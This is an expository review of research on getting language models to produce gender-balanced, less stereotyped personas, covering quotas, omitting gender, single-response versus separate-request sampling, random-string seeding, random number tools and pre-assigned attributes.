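A set of personas can meet any gender quota and still describe women and men in stereotyped ways. The addiction personas, for example, included equal numbers of women and men overall, and Salminen, Liu and colleagues describe the split in the 150 open cases as "perfect gender parity". Yet the men were more likely to be construction workers, software developers or unemployed, and the women were more likely to be nurses, event planners or baristas. There were only nine construction workers and eight nurses among the 450 personas, but these differences fit the pattern in much larger studies.

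Human reviewers didn't find the personas very stereotyped. Five health professionals rated 30 personas, 15 of women and 15 of men, and gave an average of 2.98 on a scale where 7 was the most stereotypical. Four members of the research team gave even lower scores. The ratings of women and men did not differ notably.

Both findings can be true. The stereotype is visible only across many personas, when nearly all the nurses are women, so someone who reads them one by one can miss it. A quota might even make it easier to miss, by giving a team a reason to stop checking.

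Adding more personas from a group can also spread a distorted picture of it. Amin and colleagues warn that models tend to exaggerate the traits of marginalised people. In one article they reviewed, models portrayed people with physical disabilities mainly as "in wheelchairs". Another found that personas of autistic people reinforced harmful stereotypes about gender differences. If a model reduces women to a few traits in the same way, asking for more women will repeat those traits in more personas.

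The problem is older than language models. Hill, Haag and colleagues (2017), in *Gender-Inclusiveness Personas vs. Stereotyping*, cite an analysis which found that the creators of personas in use had presented women and men as equally competent but relied on stereotypes about their warmth. Turner and Turner mention a related failure, in which attempts to include more ethnic groups produced personas with different skin colours but the same bland character.

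Someone who favours equal numbers could reply that better instructions would solve part of this. A prompt can ask for men to make up half of the nurses as well as half of the whole set. Salminen, Liu and colleagues similarly suggest changing a female persona's job from nurse to software developer. That works for jobs because they can be counted, but it is harder to set a quota for warmth, ambition or how much attention a description gives to someone's looks.

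The addiction personas were less stereotyped in their treatment of physical appearance than the GPT-3 stories that Lucy and Bamman studied. GPT-4 mentioned appearance in only eight of the 450 personas, and made it a specific attribute of the person in only four, three of them women. Portrayal can evidently vary a lot with the model and the task, so a stereotyped gender ratio in one set of texts doesn't prove that the descriptions in another set are stereotyped.

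### Leaving gender out

If a persona's gender invites stereotypes, one option is to leave it out. *Social Simulacra* (Park, Morris and colleagues, 2022) does this in a tool for people planning a new community on the discussion site Reddit. The designer describes the community's purpose and rules, then writes roughly ten personas, each with a name and a short phrase such as "a tennis fan rooting for Roger Federer". GPT-3 extends the list to 1,000 personas by default and writes the posts and replies they might leave. The designer can see how a troll might behave, add a rule, and generate the community again.

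The generated conversations were fairly convincing. Park and colleagues recreated 50 real communities from their goals and rules alone and showed people pairs of conversations, one real and one generated. People misidentified 41% of the pairs, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

GPT-3 could have taken each persona's gender and race into account, but Park and colleagues kept both out of the tool's interface. They explain in a footnote that recent writing on personas recommends describing behaviour rather than demographics, to avoid stereotyping. They cite Inclusive Software's *Describing Personas*, an essay by the design researcher Indi Young.

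Young argues that demographic details trigger assumptions that designers may not notice. Each reader interprets a phrase such as "single mother" or "good at math" through people they have known and things they have read. She would keep the research behind the persona but replace the demographics with the person's reasoning, which she says rarely varies by demographic group. A persona for a banking app might then describe someone who checks every charge twice because a mistake once left them unable to pay the rent. The team would learn what this person needs from the app without learning their age or gender.

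Most prompts for generated personas do nearly the opposite. In the collection by Salminen and colleagues, age was the most commonly requested detail, while only two of the 27 articles used prompts that requested goals and two used prompts that requested needs. On Young's view, a request for gender balance would add another demographic instruction to prompts that already include too little about what people are trying to do.

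Design research gives some support to the worry about stereotypes. Turner and Turner describe stereotyping as a mental shortcut that people use even when they believe they don't, and they doubt that designers can easily avoid it. They cite its effect on early word processors, whose designers assumed that the secretaries using them were women who would always be novices.

But some tasks need gender. Hill and colleagues studied GenderMag, a method for finding software features that work less well for women or for men. Its personas differ in five ways, including confidence with computers, attitude to risk and willingness to experiment with unfamiliar features. Research has found that these traits cluster by gender. Abby has traits more common among women, Tim has traits more common among men, and Patricia and Patrick share a set in between. Design teams at three American companies used the method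 and found problems in 25% of the features they evaluated.

Hill and colleagues worried that Abby might lead designers to think all women use software as she does. In earlier studies, people had judged GenderMag personas with more masculine traits as more competent, although the creators had written them all to be equally so. To weaken the association between Abby's habits and her gender, Hill and colleagues showed some participants her profile with four photographs of different women and men. Other participants saw the original, with one photograph of a young white woman. The description of Abby was the same in both, apart from a footnote explaining the extra pictures.

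The experiment had 86 participants. Fourteen were software professionals in Germany, whose eye movements the researchers tracked, and the rest were mostly students in the United States. With four photographs, participants considered a wider range of genders and engaged with the persona just as much. This result is encouraging for people who want to keep gender without letting it define the persona. It can't show whether removing gender would work better, because both versions showed people of a visible gender and used the name Abby.

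Removing gender from a persona is also difficult, because readers tend to assume one. Hill and colleagues write that people form impressions of others largely automatically, and personas rely on this. In Turner and Turner's example, a visitor looking for a school caretaker will approach an older man before a young woman. Readers of a caretaker persona with no stated gender would probably make the same guess.

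Language models supply a gender too. The interface in Social Simulacra had no field for gender, but the personas still had genders, which came from the designer's examples and from GPT-3. The prompts printed in the paper call the persona Layla Li "she" and Tom Cheng "he", and one sample conversation includes "a single mom", the kind of phrase that Young warns against. Since GPT-3 invented more men than women in stories, the 1,000 personas could easily have been unbalanced unless the designer's examples counteracted that tendency.

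A designer could go further and remove these cues. Park and colleagues note that usernames can replace the full names, and a prompt could use "they" for everyone. This suits an online forum, where people often don't know each other's gender, but it would be awkward in a story or a detailed profile.

In *Know What People Are Thinking?*, Young describes her categories of reasoning, which she calls thinking styles, as "demographics-free" to distinguish them from personas and market segments. But Rosenverse's page *Indi Young* quotes her as recommending "diverse characters who represent thinking styles" as a way to break down stereotypes. Her approach therefore leaves gender out while the team works out how people think, and brings it back when the team creates a character for each style and someone has to decide how many should be women.

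### Where the views part

These views are partly compatible. A team could organise its personas by reasoning, ask for equal numbers of women and men, and then check how the model describes them. The remaining disagreement is about three questions.

One question is whether models follow an instruction to balance gender. GPT-4 got the gender right in every addiction persona, but those prompts stated each person's gender, which is much easier to follow than a ratio. If models can't follow a ratio, the instruction gives false reassurance, and people who want to match a real population will need another method as well.

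Another question is whether asking for balance changes how a model portrays men and women, as well as how many of each it writes. The objection that quotas miss the harm is much weaker if the model also writes more male nurses and more ambitious women, rather than just changing names and pronouns.

The last question is which ratio is right. Experiments can measure how far a set of personas is from a target, but the right target depends on what the personas are for. Leaving gender out avoids choosing a ratio only if neither the model nor the reader fills it in.

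## Asking for a balanced set in one response

Asking for gender balance works fairly well when a model writes all the characters in one response. In the main test, most sets came out exactly even, and most of the others seem to have been off by only a character or two. Much of this balance probably comes from writing the characters together, because models write fairly balanced sets even without being asked.

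### Twenty-four stories at a time

Dimgba and colleagues tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Llama 3.1 70B and GPT-4 Turbo on 25 broad occupational groups from the US Bureau of Labor Statistics, such as healthcare, management and the military. Each model got three prompts per group, and each prompt asked for 24 stories about meeting people who work in that field, for 5,400 stories in all.

The plain prompt asked only that the characters "have an ethnicity and gender". The second prompt asked for an "equal and balanced proportion" of both. The third was part of a method called BAME (Bias Analysis and Mitigation through Explanation). The researchers counted the genders and ethnicities in the plain batch, showed the model the counts, and asked it why the characters were distributed that way and which words in the prompt had influenced it. Then they requested a new batch, again asking for balance, and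 told the model to consider its explanation.

The table gives the share of occupational groups with exactly 12 women and 12 men, and the shares with more of one gender. Each group accounts for 4%.

| Model | Prompt | Women overall | Groups with 12 and 12 | Groups with more women | Groups with more men |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Plain | 51.5% | 44% | 44% | 12% |
| | Balance requested | 51.8% | 64% | 36% | 0% |
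| | BAME | 50.2% | 84% | 12% | 4% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | Plain | 51.5% | 32% | 40% | 28% |
| | Balance requested | 50.3% | 84% | 12% | 4% |
| | BAME | 50.3% | 68% | 20% | 12% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | Plain | 51.5% | 40% | 44% | 16% |
| | Balance requested | 52.9% | 44% | 52% | 4% |
| | BAME | 53.8% | 32% | 68% | 0% |

Across the three models, the plain prompt produced an exact gender split in 29 of 75 sets. Adding one sentence that asked for balance raised that to 48. BAME, a more elaborate method, reached 46, so for gender the added sentence did as well.

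The results for individual models are less certain. Each share comes from 25 groups with one batch each, so two shares need to differ by roughly 25 points before chance is an unlikely explanation. Llama's rise from 32% to 84% is well above that threshold, as is Claude's rise from 44% to 84% with BAME. Claude's smaller rise with the simple request and Llama's fall from 84% to 68% are below it. GPT-4's share of exact splits hardly changed. When Dimgba and colleagues repeated the same prompt, the proportions varied by up to four percentage points, or about one character in 24, which is enough to turn a 12–12 group into a 13–11 one.

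### What the totals hide

Every total in the table is between 50% and 54% women. Dimgba and colleagues conclude that the models already showed little gender disparity and that BAME had limited room to reduce it. The counts by group show more room for improvement. With the plain prompt, 51.5% of Llama's characters were women, but only eight of its 25 groups had equal numbers of women and men. Ten had more women and seven had more men, so the surpluses mostly cancelled out in the total.

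The paper doesn't give the size of each surplus, but suppose that all 17 uneven groups split 15 to 9 in one direction or the other. The number of women would be

(10 × 15) + (7 × 9) + (8 × 12) = 309

which is exactly 51.5% of 600. The gap from an even target would be 1.5 percentage points in the pooled set and 12.5 points in each of the 17 uneven groups. Someone who used only one of those groups, say to illustrate a careers leaflet about construction, would get a clearly lopsided set.

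Counting exact splits has the opposite fault, because it treats 13–11 as just as bad as 24–0. This makes GPT-4 look worse than it was. With BAME, it wrote more women than men in 17 groups and more men in none, so no group offset another. Women made up 53.8% of its 600 characters, about 23 more than an even split. That averages 1.4 extra women in each of the 17 groups, so most of them must have split 13 to 11, a difference few designers would notice.

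The unbalanced sets usually had more women, however. When the prompt asked for balance, 25 of the 75 sets had more women and only two had more men. With the plain prompt, the figures were 32 and 14. The instruction removed most of the male majorities but only about a fifth of the female ones. If a team combined many such batches, the errors might not average out.

### A quota rather than a coin

A model that chose each character's gender independently, with even odds, would rarely produce exactly 12 women. There are 2²⁴, or 16,777,216, equally likely sequences of 24 coin flips, and 2,704,156 of them contain exactly 12 heads:

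P(12 of 24) = 2,704,156 / 16,777,216 ≈ 0.16

By chance, about four of 25 groups would have an exact split. Llama produced 21 exact splits when the prompt asked for balance, and Claude produced 21 with BAME. The probability of 21 or more by chance is less than one in a trillion. These models were filling a quota, so the gender of each new character depended on the earlier ones or on a plan for the whole set. The plain prompt also produced more exact splits than expected by chance, with eight to 11 per model, although it didn't mention balance.

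The easiest way to fill an even quota is to alternate. Dimgba and colleagues printed the reasoning text of another model, Qwen2.5-Max, for the plain prompt about architecture and engineering. The text includes a plan to alternate between male and female characters, and the first four listed follow it: a female architect, a male civil engineer, a female structural engineer and a male mechanical engineer. The published results for this model cover only ethnicity, so it isn't clear whether the pattern lasted for all 24 stories.

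Models do something similar with actual coin flips. Van Koevering and Kleinberg (2024), in *Heads, Tails, and AI Fails*, asked six models to flip 20 coins in one response. A fair coin changes sides an average of 3.5 times in eight flips, but most of the models changed about five times, and their sequences had close to half heads more often than chance would produce. At a temperature of zero, GPT-4 often simply alternated heads and tails. The tendency also appeared when the researchers asked for patients to be assigned at random to treatment or control, which is closer to handing out genders. When they asked for a single flip at a temperature of 1, GPT-4 gave heads 89% of the time and Llama 3 gave nothing else. The balance came from writing the flips together. (Experiments on separate requests show more directly how much the earlier answers help.)

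The comparison between coin flips and personas may not hold in every format. Llama 3 switched between heads and tails on 65% of flips when it put spaces between the letters, but on only 38% when it left the spaces out. In a batch of full personas, hundreds of words can separate one gender from the next.

A quota can also override the usual link between a name and a gender. One of Llama's BAME stories introduces "Chef Jamal" as an African American woman, although Jamal is normally a man's name. One story is weak evidence, but we would expect this kind of mismatch when a model has to fit a character to a quota.

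### What the explanations added

BAME's results for gender are hard to attribute to the explanations, because its final prompt also asked for an equal proportion of genders "within each ethnicity", which the simpler request did not. The study's target was four ethnic groups of equal size, so a set of 24 that met both requirements would contain three women and three men from each group, and therefore 12 women and 12 men overall. Claude's improvement may have come from this more detailed quota, but Dimgba and colleagues did not test the phrase without the explanations.

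The explanations varied in quality. Claude wrote that cooking and serving have historically been feminine roles in many cultures, which might have influenced its food service characters. GPT-4 described its food service characters as an intentional effort to be diverse, which identifies no bias to correct. For personal care, it replied that it could not see the responses in question. The lack of a usable explanation might be why BAME did not help GPT-4 with gender. Dimgba and colleagues treat the explanations only as text that reveals recurring associations, not as true accounts of how the models work.

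BAME had a clearer effect on the eight combinations of gender and ethnicity, each of which had a target of three characters per batch. When the prompt simply asked for balance, Claude's averages for these combinations ranged from 0.5 to 1.8 times the target, or about 1.5 to 5.4 characters. With BAME, the range narrowed to 0.7 to 1.3 times the target. Llama's range narrowed by a similar amount and GPT-4's only slightly. A set with exactly 12 women can therefore still include very few women of a particular ethnicity, and a prompt that mentions only gender doesn't tell the model to avoid this.

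### Limits of the design

The plain prompt is a poor substitute for one that leaves gender open, because it includes an instruction to give every character a gender and an ethnicity. This makes both prominent and may encourage variety even without a request for balance. If the original prompt didn't mention gender, the balance request could produce a larger improvement, or a smaller one if the model relies on the explicit labels to keep count. Some of Claude's BAME stories put the label straight after the name, as in "Sarah (White female)", which makes the earlier genders easy to find in the text.

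The stories were also far shorter than a designer would want a persona to be. A designer could lengthen them by having the model expand each character afterwards, as Salminen, Liu and colleagues did with their addiction personas.

Dimgba and colleagues counted only women and men, citing a lack of data and established methods for other genders. This matters more for newer models, since the reasoning text from both o4-mini and Qwen2.5-Max included plans for non-binary characters in the art and design stories. A set with 11 women, 11 men and two non-binary people has equal numbers of women and men but would not meet a target of 12 and 12. The request for "equal" genders doesn't specify whether a model should aim for two equal groups or three.

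The researchers compared the words the models used to describe people across ethnicities but not across genders, so their study can't show whether the balanced prompts changed how the models portrayed women.

### Self-criticism in an older model

Asking for variety within one response did not always work this well. In *Improving Diversity of Demographic Representation in Large Language Models*, Lahoti, Blumm and colleagues (2023) asked Flan-PaLM 540B, a Google model, to name real people in 105 professions. They used prompts such as "Name some ceos that inspire you" and looked up each person's gender in a database. On average, about 99% of the people in a response had the same gender. Adding an instruction to answer "such that it has diversity" made almost no difference.

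They then had the model criticise its own answer, in four steps:

1. The model answers the question as usual.
2. It writes several critiques that identify ways in which the answer lacks diversity and suggest improvements.
3. It receives all the critiques as a list and writes several new versions of the answer.
4. It votes several times on which version is the most diverse and best answers the question, and the version with the most votes wins.

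In the CEO example, the first answer was Mark Zuckerberg and Bill Gates. In one critique, the model wrote that the answer should include people who are "not just men", but the winning revision still included only two women (Mary Barra and Ginni Rometty) among its ten chief executives.

The overall results are similar. Lahoti and colleagues sorted people into male, female and other, then measured the difference between the shares of the most and least common categories. If "other" was nearly always empty, this difference is roughly the share of people with the more common gender. But the model often answered without naming anyone, and the researchers scored every such response as completely one-sided. The last column of the table is calculated to exclude those responses.

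| Method | Average score | Responses that named someone | Score among those responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| No instruction | 0.99 | 26% | about 0.96 |
| Instruction to be diverse | 0.99 | 24% | about 0.96 |
| Self-criticism | 0.89 | 93% | about 0.88 |
| Self-criticism with five worked examples | 0.83 | 96% | about 0.82 |

Self-criticism helped even after this correction, but on average more than 80% of the people in a list still had the same gender. Human raters preferred the revised answers for diversity in 89.5% of their ratings. However, they were judging the overall mix of people and cultures, and ethnic diversity improved more than gender diversity.

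Three differences could explain why Claude and Llama did so much better two years later: they are newer models, the prompt asked for equal proportions and not just diversity, and the task was to invent people, which is easier to balance than naming famous ones because most well-known chief executives are men. No study separates these explanations. *Multilingual Prompting for Improving LLM Generation Diversity* (2025) reused the same set of questions with later methods, but it scored the names by nationality, ethnicity and region, not by gender.

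### Equal numbers of similar people

GPT-4o can balance a set even when the prompt doesn't mention gender or diversity. In *The Impostor is Among Us*, Lazik, Katins and colleagues (2025) asked it for ten user personas in one response, specifying details such as name, age, occupation and attitude to technology. It wrote five men and five women, alternating between them. The even split alone would be weak evidence of balancing, since ten coin flips give five heads about 25% of the time, but they alternate perfectly only about 0.2% of the time.

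The personas were much less varied in other ways. All ten were between 27 and 50 years old and had white-collar jobs in technology, business or management, including software engineer, data analyst, HR manager and chief executive. Two members of the research team judged all the personas stereotypical and noted that many had hobbies similar to their work.

Lazik and colleagues also collected one persona each from ten researchers and practitioners in human-computer interaction. This set was far less balanced by gender, with seven men, two women and one non-binary person, but its ages ranged from 10 to 72 and it included a firefighter, a gardener, an artist, a schoolchild, several retired people and someone out of work. The 54 participants who rated both sets, without knowing which was which, found GPT-4o's personas clearer and more informative but also more stereotypical. A design team that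 checked only the gender ratio would have chosen GPT-4o's set, which included no retired or unemployed people.

This was one batch from one model, so other batches may be more varied. But it shows that a model can alternate genders without varying anything else about the people it invents.

Alternation also does not determine which jobs go to women. Dimgba and colleagues used broad occupational groups, so a healthcare set with 12 female nurses and 12 male surgeons would count as balanced. They acknowledge that they did not examine individual occupations. Cao and colleagues did, using batches of 20 "diverse" profiles, and found a strong link between gender and occupation in models as recent as GPT-5. None of these studies tested a prompt that asks for equal numbers of women and men within each job.

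## Asking for balance across separate requests

Asking for equal numbers of women and men works poorly when each persona comes from a separate request. The model has no access to the other personas, so it can meet the ratio only by choosing at random, and most models give the more likely answer almost every time. Two methods work well on simple choices. The model can write a random string and derive its choice from that string, or it can use a random number generator.

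### What a ratio asks of the model

The software already draws each token at random, so the model only has to supply the right probabilities. If half of the personas should be women and each persona begins with a name, the probabilities of the women's names need to add up to 0.5.

Models often fail to produce a requested ratio across separate requests, even when they can state it correctly. Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, told GPT-4o to answer A with 70% probability and B with 30%. It answered A in all 200 calls. When they swapped the percentages, it switched to B, so the numbers did affect its answer. When they asked it to describe the distribution in a single response, it correctly gave 70% and 30%.

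### A step instead of a slope

In *Failure to Mix*, Yang and Zhang told eight models to answer "1" with a given probability and "0" otherwise, and sent 100 separate requests for each probability. In all eight models, the share of "1" answers jumped abruptly instead of rising in proportion to the requested probability. At 49%, the models still answered "0" nearly every time, and just above 50% they switched to "1". When the prompt asked for "1" 45% of the time, Gemini 2.5 Pro gave it in 2% of its answers. Raising Gemini's temperature to 2, the maximum, had almost no effect.

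If a model treats gender this way and the target share of women is *t*, then

gap = min(*t*, 1 − *t*)

When a prompt specifies 30% women, the model produces none, a gap of 0.30. The gap is largest when the target is just above or below one half, which is roughly what people who want gender balance ask for.

When a prompt gives two answers equal probability, something other than the probabilities must determine which one the model picks. Yang and Zhang tested this with pairs of words. Gemini 2.5 Pro strongly preferred "sun" to "moon", Claude Sonnet 4.5 preferred "moon", and Qwen 3 mostly chose whichever word came first. However, these preferences had less effect than the probabilities in the prompt. Gemini stopped choosing "sun" altogether when the prompt gave it a probability of 49%.

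Letting the model work out the ratio doesn't help either. In another test, five models had to assign a piece of genetic data to one of two genes. All five correctly reasoned that they should choose the first gene 40% of the time, but almost never chose it. A prompt that tells a model to match the real workforce could fail in the same way, even if the model recalls the right statistics.

The models matched the requested probabilities more closely when they gave several answers in one response. With two answers, the first followed the step as before, and the second usually compensated. At 49%, the first answer was nearly always "0" and the second nearly always "1". Just above 50%, the order reversed. Yang and Zhang scored the average of the answers on a scale from 0, where a model follows the requested probabilities, to 1, a perfect step. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.50 with two answers per response,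 0.25 with three and 0.14 with ten.

Even with ten answers, the last one taken alone was still far from the requested probability. The models kept the total close to the target instead of choosing each answer at random. When the prompt asked for "1" 15% of the time, most tended to give exactly one "1" in a set of ten, which random draws would do only 35% of the time, but Qwen 3 gave none in 98.8% of its sets. A separate request contains only a first answer, so the model has no earlier answers to balance it against.

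### A thousand people in coats

Zhao, Du and Wang (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Bad Dice Players*, ran a test much closer to a persona request. They asked six models 1,000 times each, in separate requests, to write an image-generator prompt describing a person in a coat. They specified target shares for gender (49.5% men and 50.5% women, from US census figures), ethnicity, height and coat colour, and told the models to choose each trait independently. They also tested gender alone on five of the models.

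| Model | Men, with four traits to choose | Gap from target (percentage points) | Men, with only gender to choose |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 75.0% | 25.5 | not tested |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 60.4% | 10.9 | 51.9% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 31.7% | 17.8 | 3.1% |
| Qwen3 32B | 29.3% | 20.2 | 2.3% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 21.3% | 28.2 | 0.2% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 2.8% | 46.7 | 0.0% |

Chance would rarely move the share by more than about three points over 1,000 requests, so every model missed the target in the four-trait test. Some of the other traits were even further from their targets. Llama 3.3 made 96% of the coats green, although the prompt asked for seven colours in equal shares.

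When gender was the only trait, four of the five models wrote almost only women. The step predicts this, because the target gives women a one-point majority. DeepSeek was the exception, and its 51.9% is close enough to 49.5% that the difference could be chance.

The four-trait results are harder to explain, because two models favoured men and most of the others wrote a mixture. A one-point majority is nearly a tie, and it may have influenced the models less in a longer prompt that also had them choose three other traits. Each model's own tendencies would then matter more, as they did with "sun" and "moon".

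The example in the prompt, a Hispanic woman in a blue coat, may also have affected the gender balance. GPT-4o wrote no Hispanic people and no blue coats, and DeepSeek wrote few of either, so both seem to have avoided repeating the example. Both also wrote more men than women. Qwen3 and Llama 4 Scout did the opposite, writing more Hispanic people and blue coats than the targets called for, and mostly women. Llama 3.3 and GPT-OSS don't fit this pattern, since they wrote few Hispanic people or blue coats but still wrote more women than men. Zhao and colleagues did not report a version with a man in the example, so this explanation is a guess. Still, when a prompt includes a sample persona, it is worth checking whether changing the persona's gender changes the results.

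A model's performance on abstract choices poorly predicts how it will handle people. Zhao and colleagues also asked 11 models for random numbers from 15 mathematical distributions, one number per request. Ten models failed on all 15, and Llama 4 Scout passed only on a coin weighted 70 to 30, yet it made 97% of its people women. Jiang and colleagues found that stating a ratio often widened the gap compared with leaving it out.

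### Why models settle on one answer

Post-training seems to cause much of the problem. Jang and colleagues compared three base models with the assistants made from them. On a fair coin, the gap for Llama 3.1 8B was 0.05 before post-training and 0.41 after it. In OLMo 2, the average distance from five target distributions rose with each stage of post-training, from 0.24 to 0.44. The base models were much closer to the targets, though still unreliable. Extra training on text without instructions did not make Qwen2.5 worse, which suggests that the cause is training on instructions and not just more training.

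*The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs* (Gu, De and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar difference when models pick a random digit. A reasoning version of OLMo 3 gave one digit a probability of 69%, while its base model gave no digit more than 14%.

A likely explanation is that post-training usually scores one response at a time, so a model gets no reward for varying its answers across calls. If one answer scores even slightly better than another, the model scores highest by giving that answer every time. Jang and colleagues suggest scoring groups of responses together, but they did not try it.

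Changing the temperature can't repair the probabilities. If *g* is the difference between the logarithms of the probabilities of two answers at a temperature of 1, then at temperature *T* the likelier answer is

*e*^(*g*/*T*)

times as likely as the other. Jang and colleagues found differences of 14 or more on some targets. At a temperature of 1, a difference of 14 means that the second answer appears about once in 1.2 million calls. Restoring a 70 to 30 split would take a temperature of about 16.5, while the maximum for GPT-4o is 2. No finite temperature would produce an even split. Even modest increases can damage the text, and GPT-4o wrote garbled output in some of the tests by Zhao and colleagues at a temperature of only 1.2.

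The same problem affects researchers who use personas as survey respondents. When Jang and colleagues gave GPT-4o each pair of persona and question 50 times, it gave the same answer every time for 57% of the pairs. A researcher who repeats a question to see how much a persona's answers vary may therefore find no variation.

### Tests of newer models

The newest models tested are no better without help. In *Do Language Models Mix?*, from November 2026, Foster had six models choose between two letters with stated probabilities from 1% to 99%. Whenever the probabilities differed, Claude Haiku 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash always chose the likelier letter. GPT-6 Luna chose the less likely letter six times in 960, when the stated probabilities implied about 166. Reasoning before answering can make this worse, as it did for Qwen3.8 27B, whose average error roughly doubled from 9.1 to 18.4 percentage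 points.

When both letters had a probability of one half, Luna chose whichever letter the instruction to randomise named first in 84% of cases, and Haiku did so in 63%. Gemini did so in 51% of cases overall, but its rate varied with the order in which the prompt also listed the two options, from 35% when the letter named first in the instruction was first in the list to 67% when it was second. If a persona prompt always lists "woman" and "man" in the same order, a similar bias could skew the whole set.

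Other 2026 tests point the same way:

- In *Bongard* (2026), Grok 4.7, Qwen3.8 Max, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and Llama 4 Maverick each answered "heads" in 40 coin flips out of 40.
- Gu and colleagues told Gemini 3.5 Flash to choose one of four computer servers with equal probability. Over 1,024 calls, it chose one of the four only about 0.1% of the time.
- In *Evaluating Stochastic Collapse and Implicit Bias in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026), GPT-5.1's coin flips split 54 to 46 when the prompt was in Chinese, but they were highly skewed in French and Spanish.

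None of these tests asked for personas, and the largest models of late 2026 seem to be untested.

### Deriving the choice from a random string

Having the model pick a random number and then follow a rule usually fails, because models pick some numbers far more often than others. When Jang and colleagues asked GPT-4o for a random whole number from 1 to 100, it gave 42 in 78% of calls. If the rule were to write a woman for any number up to 50, at least 78% of the personas would be women. Telling GPT-4o not to pick 42 made it pick 37 about half the time.

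Misaki and Akiba (2025), in *String Seed of Thought*, ask for a long random string instead. The model writes the string, calculates a number from its characters, and uses the number to choose. Every character has a standard numerical code, so the model can simply add the codes together. Suppose it writes "k7Qz" and the rule is that an even total means a woman and an odd total means a man:

107 + 55 + 81 + 122 = 365

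The total is odd, so the persona is a man. For an uneven ratio, the model can divide the total by 100 and use the remainder. If the prompt asks for 30% women, remainders from 0 to 29 could mean a woman. Here the remainder is 65, so the persona is again a man. Real strings are longer. For example, DeepSeek-R1 wrote 32 characters in one of the paper's coin flips.

A string works better than a single number because the biases of the individual characters tend to cancel out. Suppose each of *n* characters independently has an odd code with probability *q*. The probability that the total is odd then differs from one half by

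½ × |2*q* − 1|ⁿ

If 90% of characters have odd codes, a single character gives a 90 to 10 split, while 24 characters give a split within 0.24 percentage points of even. The characters a model writes aren't independent, but Misaki and Akiba prove that more careful calculations can work even when each character depends on the earlier ones.

They tested the method on coins with 50 to 50 and 30 to 70 splits. The table shows the average gap, in percentage points, over ten sets of 100 separate answers.

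| Model | Even split, ordinary prompt | Even split, random string | 30 to 70, ordinary prompt | 30 to 70, random string |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 16.6 | 8.2 | 30.0 | 10.8 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 9.8 | 6.4 | 29.7 | 6.2 |
| QwQ-32B | 5.0 | 6.6 | 29.6 | 4.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 25.2 | 6.3 | 26.2 | 4.3 |

Even a real random number generator had average gaps of 4.9 and 4.0 points, because small sets vary by chance. The string therefore brought the two reasoning models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1, close to the best possible result on the uneven coin. GPT-4o's gap of 30 points with the ordinary prompt means it gave the more likely answer every time.

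QwQ-32B did slightly worse on the even coin when it used the string. Misaki and Akiba found that 947 of the 1,000 strings it wrote began with "7". In 50 of the 1,000 responses, it used only the first character to decide, and the "7" led to tails in 43 of them. The instruction should therefore tell the model to use the whole string. In a harder test with nine options, strings of about 24 characters worked best, since shorter ones contained too little randomness and longer ones probably led to more arithmetic mistakes. Very small models often can't do the calculation, and the method made two of them much worse on the even coin.

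Rewording the prompt can also help when the target is an even split. With DeepSeek-R1, Misaki and Akiba used 50 versions of a prompt and shuffled the order of the options. This was the best of the alternatives they tried for equal probabilities, but it did much worse for unequal ones. Shuffling can cancel a preference for the first option, but not a preference for women or for men.

They used the method for stories but did not test it on the gender of personas. For a fable about a lemur and a light bulb, DeepSeek-R1 used different parts of one string to choose the setting, the lemur's character and the moral. A persona prompt could have the model choose gender, age and occupation in the same way, which might also weaken the link between gender and job.

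### Giving the model a random number generator

A model that can call a random number generator doesn't need to invent a string. Foster gave all six models a tool that returns a random number between 0 and 1. To write a woman 30% of the time, a model would call the tool and choose a woman if the number is below 0.3. The table shows the average error across nine target probabilities, in percentage points.

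| Model | Without the tool | With the tool | Expected from chance alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 16.8 | 2.1 | 2.5 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 18.7 | 2.7 | 2.5 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 15.5 | 3.0 | 2.5 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 17.6 | 0.9 | 1.3 |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 18.4 | 1.4 | 1.3 |
| Nemotron 3.5 Lightning | 18.7 | 1.0 | 1.3 |

With the tool, all six models came about as close to the targets as random draws would. They used it almost every time, although the prompt only said that it was available. They used it less consistently when the prompt described a game and they had to work out the probabilities themselves. In one version of the game, Gemini used the tool in only 38% of its decisions. It is therefore safer to state the ratio and tell the model to use the tool than to leave that decision to the model.

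The tool also has to return a different number each time. When Gu and colleagues let Gemini models write and run Python code, the models called a standard random number function, but the results kept repeating. The likely cause was that every request started a fresh copy of Python with the same seed, the starting value that determines which numbers the function produces. Telling the model to set the seed from the current time fixed this for Gemini 3 Pro, but Gemini 2.5 didn't always follow the instruction. Requests sent at almost the same moment could still get similar results. Having the model make up the seed brought back the original problem, because the model chose some seeds more often than others.

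Putting a new random number in each prompt avoids these difficulties. In tests by Gu and colleagues, Qwen3 models with at least four billion parameters could use such numbers to choose evenly among ten digits. But this requires a program to prepare every prompt, and that program could just as easily insert "woman" or "man" instead.

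## Taking the choice of gender away from the prompt

A program that assigns each persona's gender before the model starts writing can meet any ratio exactly. Retraining the model towards a ratio takes far more work and still leaves the exact count to chance. Retraining brought small models close to an even split when they only had to name a gender, but it has worked less reliably when models write stories.

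### Choosing the attributes first

*Tag-First* (Garrido-Muñoz, Martínez-Santiago and Montejo-Ráez, 2025) presents a tool that separates the choice of a persona's attributes from the writing. The user fills in a configuration file with attributes such as gender, race, religion and age, and gives each possible value a probability. A program draws the values, which the researchers call tags, and a language model then writes a description from them. A chatbot can help with the file, so a user could ask in plain words for a 15% chance of a non-binary persona.

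The program draws the attributes separately, so the model's tendency to pair certain jobs with one gender can't affect who gets which job. Separate draws also produce some unusual people, such as the paper's example of a wealthy, conservative 22-year-old woman from Spain who lives in Africa, works as a research assistant and sails. That suits the tool's purpose of testing other AI systems for bias. Someone who wants to match a real workforce would need to draw the occupation first, then draw the gender using the share of women in that occupation.

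Garrido-Muñoz and colleagues used the tool to produce 1,000 personas. Before the writing, a language model checked each persona's tags for contradictions or very unlikely combinations, and the researchers discarded any persona that had either. After the writing, a model classified each tag as explicit in the text, implied by it or absent. The researchers kept a persona only if at least 90% of its tags were explicit or implied.

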